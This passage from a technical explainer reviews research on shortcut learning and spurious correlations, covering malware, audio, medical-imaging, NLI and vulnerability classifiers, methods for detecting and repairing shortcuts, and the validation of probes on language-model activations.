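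In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much credit two Windows malware detectors gave to parts of a file that should be irrelevant. The detectors, MalConv and BBDNN, read a program's raw bytes. The irrelevant parts included the DOS header, which exists only for compatibility with old systems, and *slack bytes*, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections. The researchers applied integrated gradients to 210 malicious and 210 benign programs, with an empty file as the baseline. The table shows each part's share of the total attribution, calculated from squared scores.

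| Detector | Programs | Program code | Slack bytes | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

For benign programs, empty space received between a quarter and two-fifths of the credit. The exact shares are less informative because larger sections tend to receive more credit and both detectors cut off long files. All the benign programs also came from one folder of a fresh Windows installation. A next step would be to overwrite the slack bytes, which the program doesn't use, and check whether the verdict changes.

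### Recurring sounds in an audio classifier

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, combined many explanations into a short list of suspects. They chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on applause clips with laughter and another on applause clips without it. They then looked for shortcuts in four steps:

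1. Divide each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silence random combinations of them, and fit a random forest that predicts the classifier's output from the segments left audible.
2. Keep the 10% of the clip with the highest importance scores and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains, and have a language model extract the concepts that recur across 30 clips of a class but not in other classes.
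4. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models led to it.

To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, Bolaños and colleagues tested them on clips with and without sound. Each score in the table is the average of accuracy on the target class and accuracy on everything else.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
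| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method named three of them. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person could have identified by listening to the clips. It did not report the clock, the one shortcut that had not been learned, and none of the accompanying sounds appeared on the lists for the classifiers trained without them. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but a second classifier provides a comparison that a user of a single heatmap lacks.

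Clips with and without wind differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wind. The bird classifier trained without wind also did better on the windy clips (85%) than on the others (76%), so the windy clips were probably easier for other reasons, and part of the 18-point drop may be unrelated to wind. Adding wind to the same clips, or removing it, would avoid this problem.

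### Changing one feature at a time

An edit test compares each input with a copy of itself:

effect = output for the original − output for the edited copy,

averaged over many inputs. Because everything except the suspected feature stays the same, any difference in the output must come from the edit. This is the logic of Pfungst's fourteen taps, and it doesn't require access to the inside of the model.

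The result of a test with edited inputs applies to the model as trained. Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using 1,632 files by 204 competitors in a programming contest. Many competitors paste the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never use. Deleting the unused code from the test files lowered accuracy by 48%. After the unused code was also deleted from the training files and the programs were retrained, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The programs had relied heavily on the unused code, but they could learn to identify authors almost as well without it.

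A small effect from editing one feature can also mislead if the classifier can use a related feature instead, as with the snow and the wolf's face. If a hospital also records whether patients can walk, the analyst should edit that record and the scanner type together.

### UNMASK step by step

Text can contain very many patterns, so *UNMASK* automates both the search for suspicious ones and the editing of inputs. The main task it studies is deciding how two sentences are related. If the first is "The man is asleep on the train", then "The man is asleep" follows from it (entailment), "The man is awake" contradicts it, and "The man is tired of work" is neutral. The models are BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language networks, trained on the MNLI dataset.

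1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as "the sentences share more than two words". This produced 625 candidates. After a second model had checked the code and the program had merged duplicates, 172 remained.
2. **Test them against the labels.** On 70% of the examples, Fisher's exact test checks each pattern against each of the three labels. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the false discovery rate to 5%. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
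3. **Replicate.** The surviving patterns must pass again on the other 30%. The program then drops patterns that are nearly universal or predict poorly, groups those that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. **Screen for use.** The program looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the model still predicts the associated label too often. All ten patterns passed for both models.
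5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits. A pattern counts as used if its removal lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

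The scanner example with 20 patients illustrates the statistics in step 2. The odds of illness are 8 to 2 for patients on B and 2 to 8 for those on A, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 0.25, or 16. The p-value from Fisher's test is the share of all possible ways to assign ten B scans to these 20 patients that are at least this uneven, which is about 2.3%.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of them.

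| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | 8 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 7 points | BERT |
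| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7 points | Neither |

*UNMASK* cites the last row as evidence that a model may not use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The pattern was so rare that only 27 edited pairs were available, and the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. There is stronger evidence that RoBERTa doesn't use the fourth pattern, because that test had 78 pairs and found an effect close to zero.

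Film reviews served as a control. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" correlated strongly with the verdict, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. Each edit had to preserve the verdict, so a bad review presumably still expressed criticism using different words. The result therefore shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, though it may still have relied on other language of praise and criticism.

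On CivilComments, the online comments labelled as toxic or not, the program found ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Seven concerned topics such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Removing a pattern lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points, with the largest fall for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, which would make them a core feature. Editing the input shows that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use it.

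The verified patterns can also guide retraining. *UNMASK* used them to form balanced groups, which raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading.

### Does a wing-colour predictor respond to the wing?

The same kind of test applies to named attributes. A *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first scores properties that people can name, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then uses those scores to predict a label, such as a bird's species. In principle, a user can see why the model chose a species and correct a property that it got wrong, but both uses require the "red wing" score to depend on the wing itself.

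The standard test is CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same property labels, chosen by majority vote of the annotations. A model can therefore predict "red wing" correctly by recognizing the species from its head, even if the wing is out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-wide labels agreed with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model that scores much higher than that on the species-wide labels must be predicting properties that aren't visible in the picture.

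They also trained classifiers to identify the species from the annotations alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while well-known concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Noisy annotations explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that the models also get information about the species from somewhere else.

A concept score can be accurate and still carry extra information in its exact value, a problem called *leakage*. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for a dataset with ten classes. One earlier type of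 model leaked strongly in these tests, while the paper's new type showed no sign of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage isn't always bad, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that a model may need some of it when the concepts don't cover everything relevant.

Shuffling the concepts doesn't show which part of the picture a score responds to. Saralajew and colleagues review several studies that looked at this:

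- Margeloiu and colleagues published heatmaps in 2021 in which properties such as wing pattern highlighted the whole bird.
- Huang and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap was near the right body part. For most properties it wasn't, with any of eight different image networks.
- Raman and colleagues masked parts of the picture. The accuracy of the property predictions changed by at most 3.5 points, whether they masked the relevant part or an irrelevant one.
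- Jeon and colleagues deleted the relevant region and found that the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

Saralajew and colleagues got a similar result when they covered body parts. The scores of a concept embedding model, a common variant, barely changed when the relevant part was hidden. The researchers then built models that had to compute each score from a small patch of the image. A classifier could predict species from these scores with 43% accuracy, down from 72% and close to what the annotations support. But the scores for body, wing and tail properties still often came from patches showing the head. Training on species-wide labels rewards this, because the head helps identify the species and the species determines the wing label.

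A user who corrects the wing score of such a model may get an unexpected species prediction. The part of the model that predicts the species has learned to use that score as information about the head, but the correction is based on the actual wing.

### Edits that change too much

The main objection to editing is that the edited input may be unlike anything in the training data. A grey rectangle over a wing or a sudden silence in a recording is a new feature, and the model may react to that. Unrestricted permutation causes the same problem in random forests, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) addresses the resulting distortion in explanations. In the audio study, the models that described the clips seem to have described music that broke off abruptly as a beep, and "beep" ended up on the list for applause.

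To test whether an edit changes predictions only because it looks odd, an analyst can apply the same edit to a model that hasn't learned the shortcut. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, adding the hospital tag changed more than 85% of predictions to the tagged class in a network that had learned the shortcut, but fewer than 10% in a normal network, so the oddness of a pasted tag can't explain the first result. When no such model is available, the analyst can make an equally large edit somewhere irrelevant. If covering a marker lowers the score by 40 points and covering a blank corner lowers it by 5, most of the effect comes from the marker.

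Realistic edits are less likely to make the model behave abnormally, but they are harder to limit to one feature. *UNMASK* acknowledges that its rewrites can't keep every other property of the text fixed. By default, it also removes all the verified patterns in an example together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes. On CivilComments, a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time no longer found a significant effect of interjections on BERT.

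The rewrites can also change the correct answer, although a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 kept it. The rate was lower for the sentence pairs, where 5 of 50 rewrites shifted the meaning slightly, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If a model completely dropped its original prediction after each such shift, these shifts alone could lower the average probability by 10 points, about as much as many of the measured effects. But both models received the same rewrites, and for three patterns only BERT was affected. If altered meanings had caused those effects, RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have been affected too. This argument doesn't apply to the six patterns that affected both models.

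The objection about unnatural inputs is weaker when an edit has no effect. A strange grey patch might change a wing score for the wrong reason, but the scores for CUB hardly changed. The model might still use the wing when the wing is visible and the head when it isn't. Recolouring the wing can rule this out, which covering it can't, because the wing and the head then point to different answers. If the score for "red wing" stays high on a bird whose wing is now blue, the model isn't using the colour of the wing.

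## Testing on data where the correlation no longer holds

Besides recolouring a wing in a single picture, researchers can test whether a model uses the bird or its surroundings by changing which pictures go into the test set.

Suppose a same-source test set has 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with 95% of each kind on the matching background. The table compares a model that uses only the background with one that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time.

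| Group | Photographs | Background model | Bird model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The model that ignores the birds wins by five points. A larger test set from the same source would give the same result, because

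overall accuracy = sum over the groups of (share of cases × accuracy in the group),

and the shares are the same as in training. If only half of the birds were on matching backgrounds, the background model would score 50%, and if 5% were, it would score 5%. The bird model would score 90% in both cases. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, sets a floor: overall accuracy can't fall below it however the shares change, as long as the cases within each group stay similar.

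The same-source test set contains 50 counterexamples, so sorting the photographs by background reveals that the first model relies on it. But this requires someone to suspect the background first, and if the correlation were perfect, the two mismatched groups would be empty. One can instead collect data from another source, where the groups occur in different proportions, or remove the core feature from the inputs and measure how well a classifier can still predict the label.

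### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The table shows the AUC of networks trained on different hospitals' images.

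| Training images | New images from the training hospitals | Images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The drops in the first two rows were statistically significant between Mount Sinai and the NIH but not in Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases.

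The network trained on both hospitals seems less impressive when we compare it with a rule that ignores the images than when we compare it with the other networks. The rule ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which gives an AUC of 0.861. AUC is calculated from pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In about 73% of these pairs, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, so the rule ties them, and each tie counts as half correct.

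The network's AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance inside either training hospital. Much of the gap between 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana comes from pooling two very different hospitals.

A second experiment gives better evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia when the rates differed. The fall in Indiana is less certain,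 again because of the 39 cases.

To see how a network could recognize a hospital, Zech and colleagues trained one to identify where each image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would not have concealed the hospital. Because these heatmaps come from the hospital classifier, they show only what the pneumonia detector could have used.

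Training and testing at one hospital wouldn't remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

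### COVID-19 and the perfect correlation

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with 408 positive images, from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

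The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images likewise did worse on the original collections, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not generalize any better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tried this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the published images might have shown clearer signs of disease.

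Swapping the left/right markers of a COVID-positive X-ray with those of a COVID-negative one changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The markers and the patients' positions differed between the image collections for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Good accuracy in a new hospital would not have shown that the networks avoided shortcuts, because data from different sources can contain the same shortcut. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images, and networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance, because half of it disappeared in the new hospitals and shortcuts probably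 explain some of the rest, though they did not measure how much.

Some shortcuts exist almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung could do well on past patients at every hospital, but miss new patients in an emergency department who don't have a tube yet.

### Other reasons for accuracy to change

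Sources can differ in their labels as well as their images. Zech and colleagues' software marked a Mount Sinai image as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other hospitals. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, the AUC was 5% to 11% higher on the external images. The researchers traced this to the human raters agreeing on a larger share of those images. A model that relied on a shortcut could therefore lose accuracy on external images because the shortcut fails there, gain as much from clearer labels, and show no drop.

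The patients can change too. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a newer set of images. The researchers considered when the images were taken, vaccination, age, sex and disease severity. They concluded that the model may not generalize well, which describes the drop more than it explains it.

A second model, trained without the suspected correlation, can help to separate these causes. If it does well on the same shifted test set, the test cases are not simply harder or badly labelled. Müller and Berens (2026) make such a comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They selected training images so that a diagnosis and a spurious feature matched in 95% of cases. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the spurious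 feature. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits in the eye, with an artificial image filter as the spurious feature. They trained some networks on these images as they were, and trained others with the rare combinations sampled more often to weaken the correlation.

The table gives the AUC on three test sets: the one supplied with the dataset, one with no correlation, and one with the correlation reversed.

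| Task | Training | Supplied | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Drusen | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Drusen | Rebalanced | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

On lung images with the correlation reversed, the ordinary network did slightly worse than chance, while the rebalanced one scored 0.84, so the images were clearly not too hard to classify. Scores on test data without the correlation gave little warning of the ordinary network's failure. In such data, the patient's sex suggests the right diagnosis as often as the wrong one, so the gains and losses from relying on it partly cancel.

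Rebalancing did not remove the spurious feature from the networks. A simple classifier could still detect the eye-scan filter from the activations used for the diagnosis with 80% accuracy, compared with 84% after ordinary training. When Müller and Berens also penalized statistical dependence between these activations and those used for the filter, the classifier's accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance, and the AUC on the reversed eye scans rose to 0.98.

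### Correlations that people cannot see

Two test sets that look identical to a person can give opposite results. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which different shares of the images used their category's setting.

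As the share rose, accuracy increased on test images compressed with the same scheme. On the original test images, weak correlations did not visibly reduce accuracy, but strong ones did. A developer who tested only on data prepared like the training data would have preferred the networks that relied most on compression.

The networks also became better at recognizing traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as resizing and the make of the camera. Testing for one kind of trace may therefore reveal sensitivity to others.

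Similar correlations occur naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, which differed in how strongly the caption's subject correlated with the camera settings. When the correlation was stronger, the camera settings interfered more with the networks' ability to recognize what was in the picture.

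### Baselines that cannot see the core feature

If the birds are cut out of every photograph and a network trained on what remains still labels 95% of the test set correctly, the backgrounds must predict the labels. This *partial-input baseline* shows that the dataset contains a shortcut that any model trained on it could use, though a model given whole photographs may not. Zech and colleagues' rule of ranking patients by hospital was a baseline of this kind.

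Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, applied the idea to software that looks for security flaws. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for this task. In 88% of them, a model had to decide whether a single function (a short, named piece of a program) was vulnerable. Often you can't tell from the function alone. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives will crash if that number is zero, but the rest of the program may ensure that it never is.

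Two researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 were actually vulnerable, and identifying the flaw in each of these required information from outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure, the researchers could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

Risse and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on word counts, which discard the order and structure of the code. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. For comparison, the table also includes the score from flagging every function, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

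| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking, but the Devign result is weaker than it looks, because flagging every function as vulnerable would score higher than word counts did. Accuracy is more informative for Devign. Word counts reached 63% and the best model 68%, compared with 52% for calling every function secure. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so they revealed no easy shortcut, though a different baseline might.

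Risse and colleagues consider spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the published scores, but acknowledge that they haven't proved that the leading models use them. The scores could have other explanations. A function that never checks for zero is more likely to be vulnerable than one that does, even if confirming it requires seeing the rest of the program. Some words may also be legitimate evidence of risk. And earlier researchers found duplicate entries in similar datasets, so a classifier might score well by recognizing functions from its training set. Still, a score of 0.96 on BigVul is poor evidence that a model can recognize security flaws when a classifier based on word counts reaches 0.86.

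A baseline can also isolate one suspected property. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that test whether positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays differ in sharpness or contrast. The two groups differed in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their positive Spanish images from one of those three, BIMCV. The two studies' findings are compatible because the negative images in DeGrave's study came from another collection, and markers and positioning are separate shortcuts from sharpness and contrast.

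The opposite experiment hides the suspected spurious features and keeps everything else. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that identify the app or malware behind encrypted internet traffic. Encryption hides message contents but leaves fields such as the sender's address readable. Blanking out addresses and port numbers lowered the accuracy of both a neural network and a decision tree on all six datasets tested. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to 83% on one dataset of VPN traffic and from 39% to 29% on a ransomware dataset.

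Blanking out server names had mixed effects, and the network's accuracy rose on three of the six datasets. On several datasets, accuracy stayed above 90% without the addresses, but this doesn't show that the classifiers had switched to core features. The test data came from the same recordings as the training data, so the remaining fields could contain shortcuts too.

Wang and colleagues therefore also compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. The distribution of TCP window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, changed far more than the distribution of packet length. A classifier that relies on window size could fail on the same app when the connection changes.

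### Retraining the last layer

A model that fails on a shifted test set may never have learned the core feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. Last-layer retraining can help distinguish between these cases. It keeps the rest of the network fixed and retrains the final layer on data in which every group is the same size.

For example, suppose the layer before the last has one activation for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer computes

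score = 1 × bird + 3 × background.

A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network calls it a landbird. The background doesn't predict the label in balanced data, so retraining the final layer on that data moves the background's weight towards zero, and the same photograph then gets a positive score. If the earlier layers had discarded all information about the bird, no choice of final-layer weights could do better than 50% on balanced data.

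A large rise in worst-group accuracy therefore means that the core feature, or something close to it, was already available in the network. Training may not have put it there, since even random weights preserve some information about the input. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would test whether it did.

A failure is harder to interpret, as Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In one of their datasets, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness matches the label in 98% of the training images. Retraining the last layer on 32 images, eight from each of the four groups, raised the average group accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.1%.

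Despite this result, the network seems to have learned the square's brightness, because another method in the study also changed only the last layer of the same network and reached 94.5%. That method used many newly generated counterexamples, whereas the 32 images came from the original training set. The network had memorized those images and already labelled them correctly, so there was almost no error left to correct. The 94.5% result also counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that the last layer may be too late in the network to separate such simple features.

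Retraining worked better on images of ovarian follicles, where the task was to recognize the follicles' stage of growth and the spurious feature was size. There were 93 retraining images per group, and the network had not memorized all of them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed the method, recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender used images it had already seen so that every repair method would have the same data.

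### When counterexamples are scarce

Delzer and Bender studied how repair methods work when data is as limited as it often is in medicine. Except for the follicle dataset, each of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the versions shown below, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, leaving eight training images and two validation images in each mismatched group.

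They compared last-layer retraining with four other methods:

- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the activations that represents the spurious feature and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction and penalizes the network for being sensitive to it.
- **CFKD** edits images until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

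The table shows accuracy in percent. The first column of numbers gives overall accuracy on the same-source validation set before any repair, and the other columns give worst-group accuracy on separate test images.

| Task and spurious feature | Validation, before | Worst group, before | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 97.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
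| Smile, watermark | 94.0 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair, gender | 92.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 99.0 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicle stage, size | 89.3 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The tissue classifier had the highest validation accuracy but classified only 9% of its worst group correctly. Most repairs helped, but only CFKD on the squares raised worst-group accuracy above 71%. The small differences for the follicles mean little because that test set had only about 150 images.

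CFKD was the most consistent method overall, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD. In a version of the tissue data with only one rare group, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

All the methods except CFKD need a group label for each image. The results above use the true labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried SpRAy, which sorts a network's heatmaps into clusters, hoping that images on which the network uses a shortcut would end up together. It worked well for the squares. For the smiles, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For hair colour, it found no usable groups, and the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. In the tissue images, it picked up a black bar across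 a few pictures instead of the colour tint.

Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results.

Even with the true groups, two validation images per rare group are too few to choose between repaired models. A model that guesses at random on the four mismatched images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, so a developer who tries 100 useless settings should expect about six to classify all four correctly. In one search, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but best on the test images when applied at the sixth.

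Measuring a group's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 cases. When 98% of cases follow the correlation, a random sample needs about 5,000 cases of a class to include 100 counterexamples. Searching for counterexamples directly would require far fewer cases, but the developer would have to know already which feature to look for.

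## Validating features found inside language models

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of activations, which every layer updates. Researchers who search these lists for properties such as whether a statement is true face the same statistical problem as geneticists who search gene-expression data for signs of disease. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 activations for each piece of text at each layer. If only 200 sentences have labels, a linear classifier with 2,304 inputs can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

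A sparse autoencoder adds many more candidates. It approximates the activations as a sum with one term for each latent:

activations ≈ z₁ × direction₁ + z₂ × direction₂ + ...

The autoencoder's *encoder* computes each latent's activity, z, and its *decoder* holds the latents' directions. Training makes the sum of these directions, weighted by their z values, match the original activations while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. Researchers hope that each latent then corresponds to one concept. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B can have 73,728 latents. If these were independent noise features, the one that best matched the labels of 200 sentences would typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with those labels.

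Language models are easier to study than tumours for two reasons. Unlabelled text is abundant, so researchers can use millions of sentences to estimate how latents vary together. They can also change any activation and rerun the model, which is like switching off a gene.

### Probes and control tasks

To train a linear probe on a language model, a researcher records the activations h of labelled sentences at one layer and fits weights w and a constant b so that

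P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for sentences with the property and low for the others. Testing the probe on new sentences shows whether it has found more than a chance correlation.

Even on new sentences, a probe can do well by memorizing. Suppose the task is to tag each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can recognize words from their activations can memorize each word's usual tag. It would score well even if the activations contained no information about grammar.

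Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be a preposition. The language model can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognizing the words and memorizing their tags. (Drawing a new tag for every occurrence wouldn't work, because nothing the probe memorized would carry over to new sentences.) They then calculated

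selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

The table shows percentages for ELMo, a language network from 2018. There are 45 possible tags. The last row uses ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained network.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
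| One hidden layer, 10 units | First layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The three probes on the first layer were almost equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This probe also often tagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect it combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" that the linear probe couldn't combine as easily.

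Probes had almost the same accuracy on real tags whether they used the second layer or the untrained network. But they were worse at memorizing random tags from the second layer, so their accuracy on real tags there probably depended less on recognizing words. Training may therefore have added something despite the similar accuracy.

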